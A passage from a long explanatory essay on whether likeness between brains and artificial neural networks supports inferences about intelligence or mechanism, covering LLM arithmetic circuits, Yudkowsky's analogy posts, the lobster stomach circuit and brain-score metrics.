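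But Nikankin and colleagues call their collection of rules "unordered", which implies that the neurons have no further organisation. The work on Llama 3.1 8B counts against this, at least for addition in layer 18, because the neurons of each period together point to the right place on their circle. The rules of thumb cover more layers and all four operations, and nobody has shown that circles explain all of these cases.

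*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives another account, reporting separate circuits for different digit positions and confirming by intervention that they affect the answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (April 2026) still described a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

### Which sums go wrong

The phrase "it predicts text" fits every procedure in the table equally well, and nobody worked out from it that Llama turns August into 8. The way a model splits up text can matter more to which procedure it uses. Llama 3.1 8B treats any whole number up to 999 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into single digits, must use a further procedure to combine them.

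Knowing the procedure helps explain the errors. If Llama adds first, four months after November gives 11 + 4 = 15, which it then has to convert to March, while four months after January gives 5, which is already the number for May. The November question should therefore be harder, whereas the two would be equally hard if Llama moved round a circle of twelve months. Feucht and colleagues found that the model answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was higher. Often only the conversion failed. When the model got a month question wrong, patching its internal result into an ordinary sum revealed the right total 63 per cent of the time.

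When GPT-J got an ordinary sum wrong, its answer was 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark point to the final step, in which the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. When the right answer is 95, for example, 85 and 105 also get high scores. An arithmometer that lost a carry from the units would also give an answer 10 too low, so someone who saw only the answers might suspect the same fault in GPT-J. If that were the problem, answers 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found that they were not.

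Other sums may fail for other reasons. *The Shape of Addition*, which studies sums of more than two numbers, attributes errors to noise that pushes an internal carry value across a threshold. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers because its rules gave the right answer slightly less total support, not because it had too few rules.

These are mostly explanations of errors that researchers had already seen. Trying to repair a model is a harder test. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a wider range of questions about months, with sums up to 96, and it got 36.3 per cent right. They then trained it only to make its internal circles more regular, without scoring its answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, about the same as the 71.9 per cent from training on the correct answers.

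This is strong evidence that the circles are relevant. But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. The training must have changed something else that affects accuracy, and the existing account of the procedure does not include it.

The wording of a question can affect a model's accuracy more than the sum does. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama which month comes a given number of months after another, with offsets of up to twelve months, it answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 19 per cent when they asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The 28 neurons still contributed to the right answers, but no one could have predicted such a large drop from what is known about how they add.

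## Arguing from likeness to the brain to intelligence

Researchers call the small units inside Llama "neurons" because the inventors of artificial neural networks took the idea from nerve cells. The name encourages some people to argue that because brains are networks of neurons and are intelligent, a big enough network of artificial neurons should be intelligent too. Others start from the differences between brains and artificial networks and conclude that the networks cannot think. The first argument resembles the locksmith's reasoning about a copied key, and the second resembles the customer's reasoning about a watch with no battery. The locksmith can reason from likeness because he knows which part of a key has to match. To reason the same way about brains and artificial networks, we would need to know which features of the brain intelligence depends on.

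Both sides need a definition of intelligence that they can test. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) defines it as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible behaviour. This definition concerns what a system can do, and leaves open whether it is conscious or understands anything.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In two 2008 blog posts, "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" and "Failure by Analogy", Yudkowsky attacked the argument that a system will be intelligent because it resembles the brain. Many kinds of magic assume that similar things are connected, for example that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. Yudkowsky thought that AI developers who boasted of brain-like networks were making the same mistake. He wrote that an artificial neuron resembles a real one about as much as a ball bearing resembles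 a foot. Even having real neurons does not make an animal very intelligent, as earthworms show.

Yudkowsky compared the argument from likeness to the brain with the claim that a computer chip can add because its drops of solder look like the beads of an abacus. A chip's designer can show, step by step, that transistors wired in this way carry out addition, and the demonstration would work even if nobody had ever made an abacus. Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to explain in the same way, without mentioning brains, how their networks would produce intelligence.

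He also suggested asking how shocked you could justifiably be if a prediction failed. Astronomers could be very shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, because they have a precise, well-tested theory of its motion. Someone who expects house prices to rise next year because they have not fallen for twenty years has no right to be shocked if they fall.

The earthworm shows why a likeness can be such weak evidence. Let N mean that an animal has neurons and I that it is intelligent. Bayes' rule gives

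P(I | N) / P(not I | N) = [P(N | I) / P(N | not I)] × [P(I) / P(not I)]

Every intelligent animal we know of has neurons, so P(N | I) is 1, but worms, snails and jellyfish have neurons too. If 99 per cent of unintelligent animals have them, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.99, and learning that an animal has neurons raises the odds that it is intelligent by about 1 per cent. A feature that people shared with chimpanzees but not with worms would be stronger evidence of intelligence. The objection therefore applies only to poor analogies. Yudkowsky accepted that analogies often work in mathematics, where a proof can check what the analogy suggests.

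### The dispute over the 2008 posts

Artificial neural networks have since become the basis of language models that settle open problems in mathematics. In the comments on Pope (2023), *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long reply to a podcast on the dangers of AI, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner accused Yudkowsky of confidently dismissing neural networks, and called this a substantial misprediction. Turner quoted another post in which Yudkowsky wrote "I'm no fan of neurons", and one that described neural networks as having failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though Yudkowsky had added that this fact alone didn't justify any particular conclusion. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* adds that Yudkowsky bet against neural networks when choosing which researchers to hire.

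Defenders answered that the posts faulted only the reasoning. A claim can be true even if almost everyone who believes it has a bad reason. One defender pointed out that if the network behind GPT-4 had been trained only to play chess, it would not have become competent in many fields. Its success therefore depended on the training task and data, not simply on its likeness to a brain.

Part of the dispute is over how to read one sentence by Yudkowsky. He wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think makes as little sense as building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it will walk, unless the network is as similar to human brains as they are to each other. Turner took this to mean that only a near-copy of a brain could think, which does not follow. A defender took it to mean that only a near-copy's likeness to a brain would justify expecting it to think,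 which is much more reasonable.

The criticism of the inference seems right, but the surrounding posts suggest that Yudkowsky also expected neural networks to disappoint, and they did not. *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (Bouchard, 2023) compares the 2008 remarks with a 2023 talk in which Yudkowsky guessed that AI would become smarter than humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

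The success of neural networks does not show that we can infer intelligence from likeness to the brain, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. We have to judge the method by all the fractions it applies to. Similarly, networks that only read handwritten digits or filter spam consist of artificial neurons too, so anyone who infers from this likeness that all such networks are intelligent will be wrong much more often than right.

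### Two better arguments from likeness

The conclusion of one improved argument is only that an intelligent network is possible. If artificial units can reproduce a real neuron's responses closely enough, then some very large artificial network could reproduce the responses of a whole brain, and no proof could show that artificial networks as a class can't do what brains do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports that matching the complexity of one biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. That is a lot of computation for one neuron, but it supports the premise. The argument doesn't show that training will ever find such a network, or that any existing network resembles it.

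Pope makes a bolder argument from shared principles of learning. In his view, brains and the best AI systems both learn mostly by predicting their input, with a relatively small amount of learning from reward. AI researchers arrived at something close to evolution's solution by looking for whatever worked well on language, without trying to copy the brain. He adds that the transformer, designed for language, can learn to recognise images, process audio and play games with almost no modification.

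This argument is better than pointing to neurons, because it rests on a shared cause and a reason to expect that cause to produce broad abilities. But neuroscientists have not settled how much of the brain's learning works by prediction. "Mostly prediction, with some reward" is also a coarse description, which may fit many systems that learn very little. Bechtel and Mundale's warning about comparing things at a convenient level of detail applies here too.

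### Birds and aircraft

Birds and aeroplanes are the usual example in these debates, and a useful one, because physics tells us which of their similarities matter. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. In level flight, lift has to equal weight. Take a gull of 1 kilogram with 0.2 square metres of wing and C = 0.8, in air of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. It needs a speed of about 10 metres per second. An airliner of 350 tonnes, with 510 square metres of wing and flaps that raise C to 1.8, needs about 79.

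The same equation covers birds and aeroplanes, and it has no term for feathers or flapping. A bird flaps largely to push itself forward, which an aeroplane does with propellers or jets. An albatross can glide long distances with its wings held still. Feathers and light bones matter to a bird only because they affect properties such as its weight and the shape of its wings.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the example in *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI. Someone who knew only neurons, which need about a millisecond to recover after firing, might expect any small computing element to need a similar rest. Transistors can switch about 800 million times as fast. In a footnote, they acknowledge that people can still learn something about aerodynamics from birds. The Wright brothers steered their aircraft by twisting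 its wings, an idea they got from watching birds and one of their most important innovations.

People can also build a flying machine without the right theory. The Montgolfier brothers, who launched the first hot-air balloons in France in 1783, believed that smoke provided the lift. Their balloons flew, but the mistake led them to favor smoky fuel. They could have corrected it by testing hot, clean air against cold smoke. To learn which features matter, people need a good theory or experiments that vary the features one at a time. Nobody has an equation for intelligence like the lift equation, which is a problem for anyone who argues that a system is intelligent because it resembles the brain, or that it isn't because it differs from the brain.

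### How brains and artificial networks differ

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic devices that are either on or off, and artificial neural networks descend from their model. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the model is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Cobb and several neuroscientists describe differences of at least six kinds:

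| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | electrical spikes that vary in rate and pattern | numbers |
| Chemistry | many signalling molecules, some of which act across whole regions | none |
| Learning | connections strengthen with use, among other processes | backpropagation, which traces errors back through the layers |
| Energy | about 20 watts | often far more |
| Data | one person's experience | up to billions of images or words |
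| Body | senses, muscles and organs | usually none |

The article establishes that these differences exist. It says much less about what each of them would prevent a network from doing.

Cobb describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches. Its firing rate signals the degree of stretch, which an on-off unit could not express. This is an objection to the 1943 model but not to modern networks, whose units can output values such as 0.3 or 0.7. In more relevant preliminary work, Srikanth Ramaswamy's laboratory at Newcastle University found that artificial neurons learn better when they fire at different rates. This is evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't identify any task that ordinary networks cannot do.

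Brain chemistry may be one difference that affects what a system can do. Neuromodulators are molecules that spread widely through the brain and help it adapt to new situations within seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says that you would have no idea where to put them in a neural network. They may be part of the reason animals keep learning throughout life, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Ramaswamy's team has proposed that networks would learn continuously if they had something similar. This is still a theory, and testing it would require two networks that differ only in whether they have such a mechanism.

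The learning rule cannot limit what a finished network can do, because networks with the same design and weights give the same outputs however they acquired those weights. The rule does affect which weights a developer is likely to find and how much time and data the search takes.

Energy use would limit a system's outputs only where power ran out, for example in a small robot. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Ramaswamy says that no neural network could ever run on so little power. He presumably means a network with a brain's abilities, since a simple perceptron needs almost none. Leo Kozachkov, another neuroscientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, doubts that the comparison is fair, because it is unclear whether the brain's total should include the energy used over hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

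Shanahan's example of the pot of water illustrates one sound argument from the lack of a body. If someone asks a chatbot with no camera whether the pot is full, the chatbot receives the same message whether the pot is full or empty. If it also starts in the same state, it must give the same answer in both cases, or the same probabilities of each answer, so it cannot be reliably right. This proof does not depend on a theory of intelligence. A camera, or any other input that differs between a full pot and an empty one, would remove the limit. Cobb makes a much stronger claim, that a maggot knows things about the world "in a way that no computer does". To test that, he would have to name something the maggot can do that a computer with sensors cannot.

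Some critics say that the output these networks lack is reasoning. Minsky wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical* that purely numerical networks are "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", and Ramaswamy says that today's networks have no way to reason like a human brain. Ramaswamy may well be right if he means that they reason by a different process, but that is a claim about mechanism, not output. If he means that they cannot reach conclusions that take people long chains of reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 refute him.

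Most of the scientists in the article do not argue that networks must fail because they are unlike brains. Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota describes AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence". An aeronautical engineer might similarly describe propellers as a new route to flight.

### Learning from little data

The best argument against inferring intelligence from likeness to the brain is that large language models train on far more language than a person hears growing up. A person who hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 220 million. Gilestro puts the training text of Llama 3.1 70B, a typical large model of 2024, at trillions of tokens. Even one trillion tokens would be more than 4,000 times the number of words that person hears.

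If networks need far more examples than people do, they should do worse than people wherever examples are scarce, as in a language with few written texts or a trade that workers learn by watching. McCoy and colleagues found that models did better on common ciphers than on rare ones, which fits this prediction, although they did not compare the models with people who had seen equally few examples.

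The cause of the gap is less clear. Backpropagation may be a wasteful way to learn. But a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, not with random connections, and it learns from sights, sounds and touch as well as words. A fair experiment would give a network a comparable starting point and a child's whole experience, which nobody knows how to do. The gap may also shrink once a network is trained, even if the training method stays the same. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, much as an adult learns a card game faster than a baby would.

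Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, an error that can be traced to a specific mechanism. Gilestro explains that a model's tokens usually contain several letters, so the individual letters are not directly available to it. This accounts for wrong letter counts without implying that the model is bad at counting in general. If the explanation is right, the model should do better when the user puts spaces between the letters. Gilestro compares the error with people's inability to work out 347 × 892 instantly. Both failures reveal something about the system's design but very little about intelligence in general.

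### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Knowing how brains work at a level between single cells and behaviour would help to show which differences matter. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience can supply this knowledge by applying them to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502. The chip has 3,510 transistors and ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari video game system.

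Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out every connection, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a kind of behaviour. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others.

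A careless researcher might announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact no transistor specialises in a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game happened to need while starting up and another did not. The other methods also found patterns:

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | several types | there is only one physical type |
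| Compare switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors seem to respond to brightness | the examples have no direct connection with it |
| Average the activity over a region | rhythms like those in brains | the rhythms are by-products |
| Check whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | in *Pitfall*, no influence of the accumulator on the registers (both store numbers) | the accumulator does affect the registers |
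| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | some patterns match the chip's clock and its read-write signal | both signals are real but explain little about the processing |

None of this led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves to the next. The simulation could predict every voltage, so Jonas and Kording had the complete rules F and G for the chip, but their analysis failed to recover the algorithm.

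"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" cautions that brains and chips differ greatly, that the study covered only the first moments of three games, and that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single operation. Still, the study gives both sides of the argument about brains reason to be careful. If these methods can suggest several types of transistor where there is only one, then a difference they reveal between a brain and a network, or a similarity such as a shared rhythm, may not matter to what either can do.

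A neuroscientist objects in the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* that the chip is a misleading stand-in for a brain. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that a game programmer can ignore transistors and a chip designer can ignore games. Learning and development do not separate levels in this way. They can change behaviour only by gradually adjusting how neurons connect and fire, which may tie single neurons more closely to things in the outside world. Researchers can erase particular memories in animals, and have found neurons in people that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Similar methods have worked on trained artificial networks, as in the studies of how language models add.

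This is a fairly good argument from likeness. The essay names the shared feature, gradual adjustment of the whole system, and infers that these methods should reveal more about any system that learned this way, whether it consists of cells or runs on silicon. The essay presents its explanation as a guess. One could test it by applying the same methods to two networks that do the same task, one trained and the other with weights set by hand.

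### The mimicry trap

While the mechanisms remain unclear, people have to judge brains and networks largely by their behaviour, and Gilestro argues that they often do so unfairly. He describes a "mimicry trap", in which a sceptic has already decided that a certain kind of being lacks an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic explains it away as imitation. Each step can be reasonable by itself, but the reasoning becomes a trap when no possible evidence would change the sceptic's mind.

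Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Her poems were so accomplished that eighteen prominent men examined her in 1772, and they confirmed that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the reasoning, not the wrongs. He also describes bumblebees that learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moved. This showed that they were not just copying, but sceptics still called such behaviour reflex.

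Gilestro offers seven tests for the trap and considers three decisive: whether any evidence could count against the sceptic, whether the sceptic relies on a missing quality that is unobservable, and whether the conclusion follows solely from what the being is. He treats an objection to how a system works, rather than to what it does, as only a warning sign, because such an objection can be valid. He asks sceptics to say in advance what measurable evidence would persuade them, and to accept the same standard for people and animals.

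This demand is sensible and would improve the argument on both sides. Gilestro is less convincing when he treats different standards for people and machines as a sign of bias. Suppose a woman and a language model get the same mark in a law exam. Thousands of people have passed the exam before her, and employers know roughly what else such people can do, such as interview a nervous client. Because she resembles them in many ways, her mark is evidence about abilities the exam didn't test. The model has no such predecessors, so its mark supports a narrower prediction. It is fair to accept that the model answered the questions correctly and still wait before assuming that it can handle the client.

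The same distinction applies to a 2025 study that Gilestro criticises. Six language models rated the credibility of news sources and agreed with experts 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance. The researchers nevertheless called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. Gilestro sees a double standard, and calling better answers an illusion does look like one. But the remark about associations can be tested. If the models mainly rely on the reputations of familiar outlets, they should do much worse with an outlet that started last week.

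Another common dismissal is that a model merely retrieves answers from its training text. Gilestro replies with his own argument from mechanism. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much, so the model cannot have stored all of it word for word. It could still have memorised particular passages, including exam questions. An examiner who suspects this should set new questions.

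Gilestro also imagines a language model that arrives on a probe from another civilisation. It has the same behaviour and internal workings as a model made by a company on Earth, but there is no record of how it was made. He thinks many people would consider it more intelligent than the one from Earth. He allows that a system's history is real evidence. But the two models would answer every question the same way, so anyone who expects the one from Earth to fail at something should expect the other to fail at it too.

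## Arguing from the same output to the same mechanism

Gilestro could stipulate that the two models in his thought experiment had the same internal workings. Researchers usually know only that two systems give similar outputs, and want to find out whether their workings also match. Inferring matching workings from similar outputs can fail, as it does for a spring watch and a battery watch, but it might still succeed nearly every time. Biologists have checked how far an output narrows down the mechanism in one small circuit of nerve cells.

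### The rhythm of a lobster's stomach

A cluster of about 30 neurons controls the muscles of a lobster's stomach. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves the rear of the stomach about every second and a half. They continue to produce it even after a researcher removes them from the animal and puts them in a dish.

Three groups of cells fire in turn. The pacemaker, a group of three linked neurons, fires bursts on its own, and each burst silences the other two groups. When the burst ends, they rebound and fire, first the lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and then the pyloric neurons (PY). LP also inhibits the pacemaker, and LP and PY inhibit each other.

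Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, investigated how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these cells and connections. Their computer model had one cell for each group and seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. Four of the connections could have any of five strengths, starting from zero, and the other three could have any of six. They simulated every combination:

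5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

The cells fired in the right order in a fifth of these circuits. Prinz and colleagues compared those circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They found that 452,516 circuits (2.2 per cent of the total) fell within the lobsters' normal range on every measure. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum.

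The normal range was wide, with cycles lasting from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. For a stricter test, the researchers picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and collected the circuits that differed from each by less than 10 per cent on every measure. These groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most of the connection strengths still varied over the full range.

The settings matter, since nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed, and a few of them can be inferred from the output. The connection from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, although half of the strengths tested were above that. A normal rhythm is therefore good evidence that this connection is weak, and it is weak in real lobsters. The speed of the rhythm is also evidence about the pacemaker, because the fast, medium and slow groups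 had different versions of it. But the rhythm is very weak evidence about most of the other connections.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. The objection is fair because a simulation shows which settings would work, not which ones animals have. Prinz and colleagues did have some evidence from animals, since measurements of a single current in the same neuron differ severalfold between individuals. Their finding also does not seem to depend on the details of their model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a different set of simulated circuits with closely matched timing, in which seven of the 15 settings still spanned more than 94 per cent of their permitted range.

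Someone who follows Bechtel and Mundale could reply that, described coarsely, all these circuits share one mechanism in which a pacemaker inhibits two followers that rebound in order. That description is enough to explain why there is a rhythm, but not to predict when the rhythm will fail.

### Heat and acid

Circuits with different settings can behave alike because the differences cancel out under ordinary conditions. Heat and acidity affect some ion channels more than others, so they can stop the differences from canceling out.

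Crabs have the same kind of circuit, and Atlantic crabs live through large changes in temperature. *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (Tang, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) reports that the relative timing of the three groups hardly changes between 7 and 23°C. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", and the temperature at which this happens varies between crabs. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder, 2019) reports such differences in live animals, so dissection alone does not explain them.

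Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, varied acidity instead. They removed the stomach circuits of 15 crabs and bathed the circuits in salt water. At the normal pH of 7.8, all 15 produced the rhythm, and they generally kept it up between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a 500-fold range of acidity. Outside that range the circuits differed. At pH 10.4, for example, one still had a strong rhythm while another's was slow and weak.

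The circuits' rhythms already varied somewhat at normal pH, and the slower ones tended to stay slower at the extremes. Haley and colleagues say the differences almost certainly came from different underlying conductances, but they did not measure the conductances in these crabs.

A simulation can fill this gap because its settings are known. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) found that models that behaved very similarly at 11°C behaved very differently at high temperatures. A model could crash in two distinct ways, and its exact settings at 11°C determined which.

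Combining heat with acid or alkali reveals differences that a single stress may not. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) warmed circuits from 29 crabs in normal, acidic or alkaline water. All the circuits kept their normal pattern below 23°C. In normal water, two circuits that the researchers describe in detail lost it at 31 and 35°C. Two in acid lost it at 23 and 27°C, and two in alkali at 25 and 27°C.

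An animal's history can also leave a hidden difference. In the unusually warm winter of 2011–12, the sea where researchers obtained their crabs was 6 to 8°C warmer than normal. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) report in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* that circuits from these crabs had an entirely normal rhythm when cool, so recordings at 11°C could not have distinguished them from other crabs' circuits. But they crashed only at 36 to 37°C, far higher than in other years.

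### How a brain score works

Researchers often compare artificial networks with brains by their internal activity rather than their behaviour. A popular metric is the brain score, which measures how well a network's internal activity predicts brain recordings.

Suppose that a person reads several hundred sentences in a scanner. The scanner measures blood flow, a rough sign of nerve activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. The researchers give the same sentences to a language model and record the numbers in one of its layers. If x is the list of numbers for a sentence and y is the response of one voxel, they look for a list of weights w that makes

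Σ(y − w·x)² + λ|w|²

as small as possible. The first term adds up the squared errors over the sentences used for fitting. The second discourages large weights, which could fit accidents in the data, and λ sets how strongly it does so. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) uses this method, called ridge regression. The weights then predict the voxel's response to other sentences, and the score is the correlation between prediction and recording.

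Scanner data are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the highest possible score, researchers use the brain activity of some participants to predict that of others. They often report a model's score as a share of this ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.30, a correlation of 0.24 becomes 80 per cent, although it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the recording.

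*The Neural Architecture of Language* (Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 language models predicted brain activity recorded while people read or listened to language. The best transformers predicted nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better, but performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also shaped for prediction.

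Some networks with random weights scored well too. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets and found that the untrained model explained nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage could explain. Its score therefore need not mean that the transformer's design is somewhat brain-like before training. They also found that earlier studies had divided the data in a way that let neighbouring sentences, which produce similar scans, be used for both fitting and testing. A model could then score well just by tracking which sentences were close together, and a trivial measure of closeness in time outscored the language models.

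Trained models predict brain responses better than sentence length alone does. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a model based on GPT-2 to choose new sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas. When new participants read them, the areas responded as predicted. This is a harder test than fitting existing recordings, but it tests how well the model predicts the strength of the response, not whether it processes sentences by the same steps as the brain.

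*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared language models with the brains of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. The models predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in all three languages. If they match the brain because both predict upcoming words, the layers with the best brain scores should also stand out on a measure of word prediction. But surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is, did not reproduce the pattern of brain scores across layers, and neither did a measure of how far each layer compresses its information. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared computations.

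A simpler possibility is that the model and the brain both track what words mean. If some voxels respond to words about food, any system whose activity distinguishes food from other subjects can help predict their responses, whatever procedure it uses.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) changed the match directly by training one version of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict brain activity badly and another to keep its match. In six participants who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, the first version had a significantly lower brain score, but the two versions did not differ significantly in language modelling. A network can therefore lose much of its match without getting worse at predicting words, though other language abilities might still depend on what it lost.

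### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the usual reasoning from such matches is a logical fallacy. A sound theory might support this conditional:

If the model does what people do, its activity will correlate with data from people.

Researchers then find the correlation and conclude that the model does what people do. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it rained last night, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it. To make the argument valid, researchers would have to assume the reverse, that any model that correlates with human data does what people do. Guest and Martin doubt that anybody would defend this assumption if it were stated openly.

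Their example resembles the one about the spring watch and the battery watch. A clockwork clock needs winding, but a digital clock showing the same time does not. Similarly, brains and networks may both correlate with scanner data, but the fact that brains think using biological mechanisms does not imply that networks do too.

Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of applying their rule only when it favours the model. Pixel changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. If correlation with people implied doing what people do, then a model that failed to do what people do would not correlate with them. Researchers do not draw that conclusion, and usually say that the model needs different training or an extra component.

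This shows that nobody treats the rule as strictly true, but the researchers' response is sometimes reasonable. A model can resemble human vision in its early stages and differ in later ones, in which case the panda example refutes only the claim that the two are alike throughout. The response is a problem when researchers claim a general likeness after each success and only a partial one after each failure.

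### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij take the objection further, arguing that scientists who try to "reverse engineer" the mind confuse two kinds of project. One is copying a substance. For example, Europeans bought Chinese porcelain for centuries before an alchemist in Saxony produced true porcelain in 1708. People trying to copy it could judge a new recipe by comparing its product with the original for properties such as whiteness and translucency. Each match gave them more reason to think they had made the same substance.

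The other project is copying a computer. IBM announced its System/360 mainframes in 1964, and the Soviet Union and its allies built machines that could run the same programs, often with different parts inside. One of these, the ES-1040, had a combination of features that no single IBM model had. It was a successful copy because it ran IBM's software, whether or not its circuits matched IBM's.

Guest and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the mind is a computer should not look to correlations for evidence of how it works. They point out that two identical laptops can show completely different pixels if one person is watching a film and the other is writing a program. A laptop and a tiny single-board computer can show the same film on very different hardware.

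The second comparison supports their point well. The first is less relevant, because researchers who calculate a brain score give the person and the model the same sentences. Two identical laptops running the same program on the same file would have much more in common inside than two laptops chosen at random. Correlation can therefore provide some information about how a computer works, even though it cannot prove that two computers work the same way. Porcelain is also an imperfect contrast, because Josiah Spode's bone china of 1794 looked much like true porcelain but contained cattle bone ash.

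### When a match counts

The obvious objection to Guest and Martin is that scientists often argue from an effect to its best explanation. A doctor infers measles from a certain rash, and a geologist infers a glacier from scratched bedrock. Guest and Martin acknowledge that this inference, called abduction, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They answer that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that the study of brains and networks has reached that stage.

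By Bayes' rule, a match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if rival mechanisms would usually produce it too, just as having neurons is weak evidence that an animal is intelligent. Suppose a network has a 20 per cent chance of working like the brain in some stated respect, and that its activity would match the brain's 90 per cent of the time if it did. If networks that work differently would match 80 per cent of the time, a match raises the chance that this network works like the brain only to 22 per cent. If they would match 5 per cent of the time, a match raises it to 82 per cent. To know how strong the evidence is, researchers have to build networks that work differently and measure how often they match.

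Feghhi and colleagues did this by testing sentence length and position, which are not a theory of how people understand language. Prinz and colleagues did it on a much larger scale for the stomach circuit. A similar search through thousands of networks in the study of navigation led to an argument that is still useful.

### Eleven thousand networks that navigate

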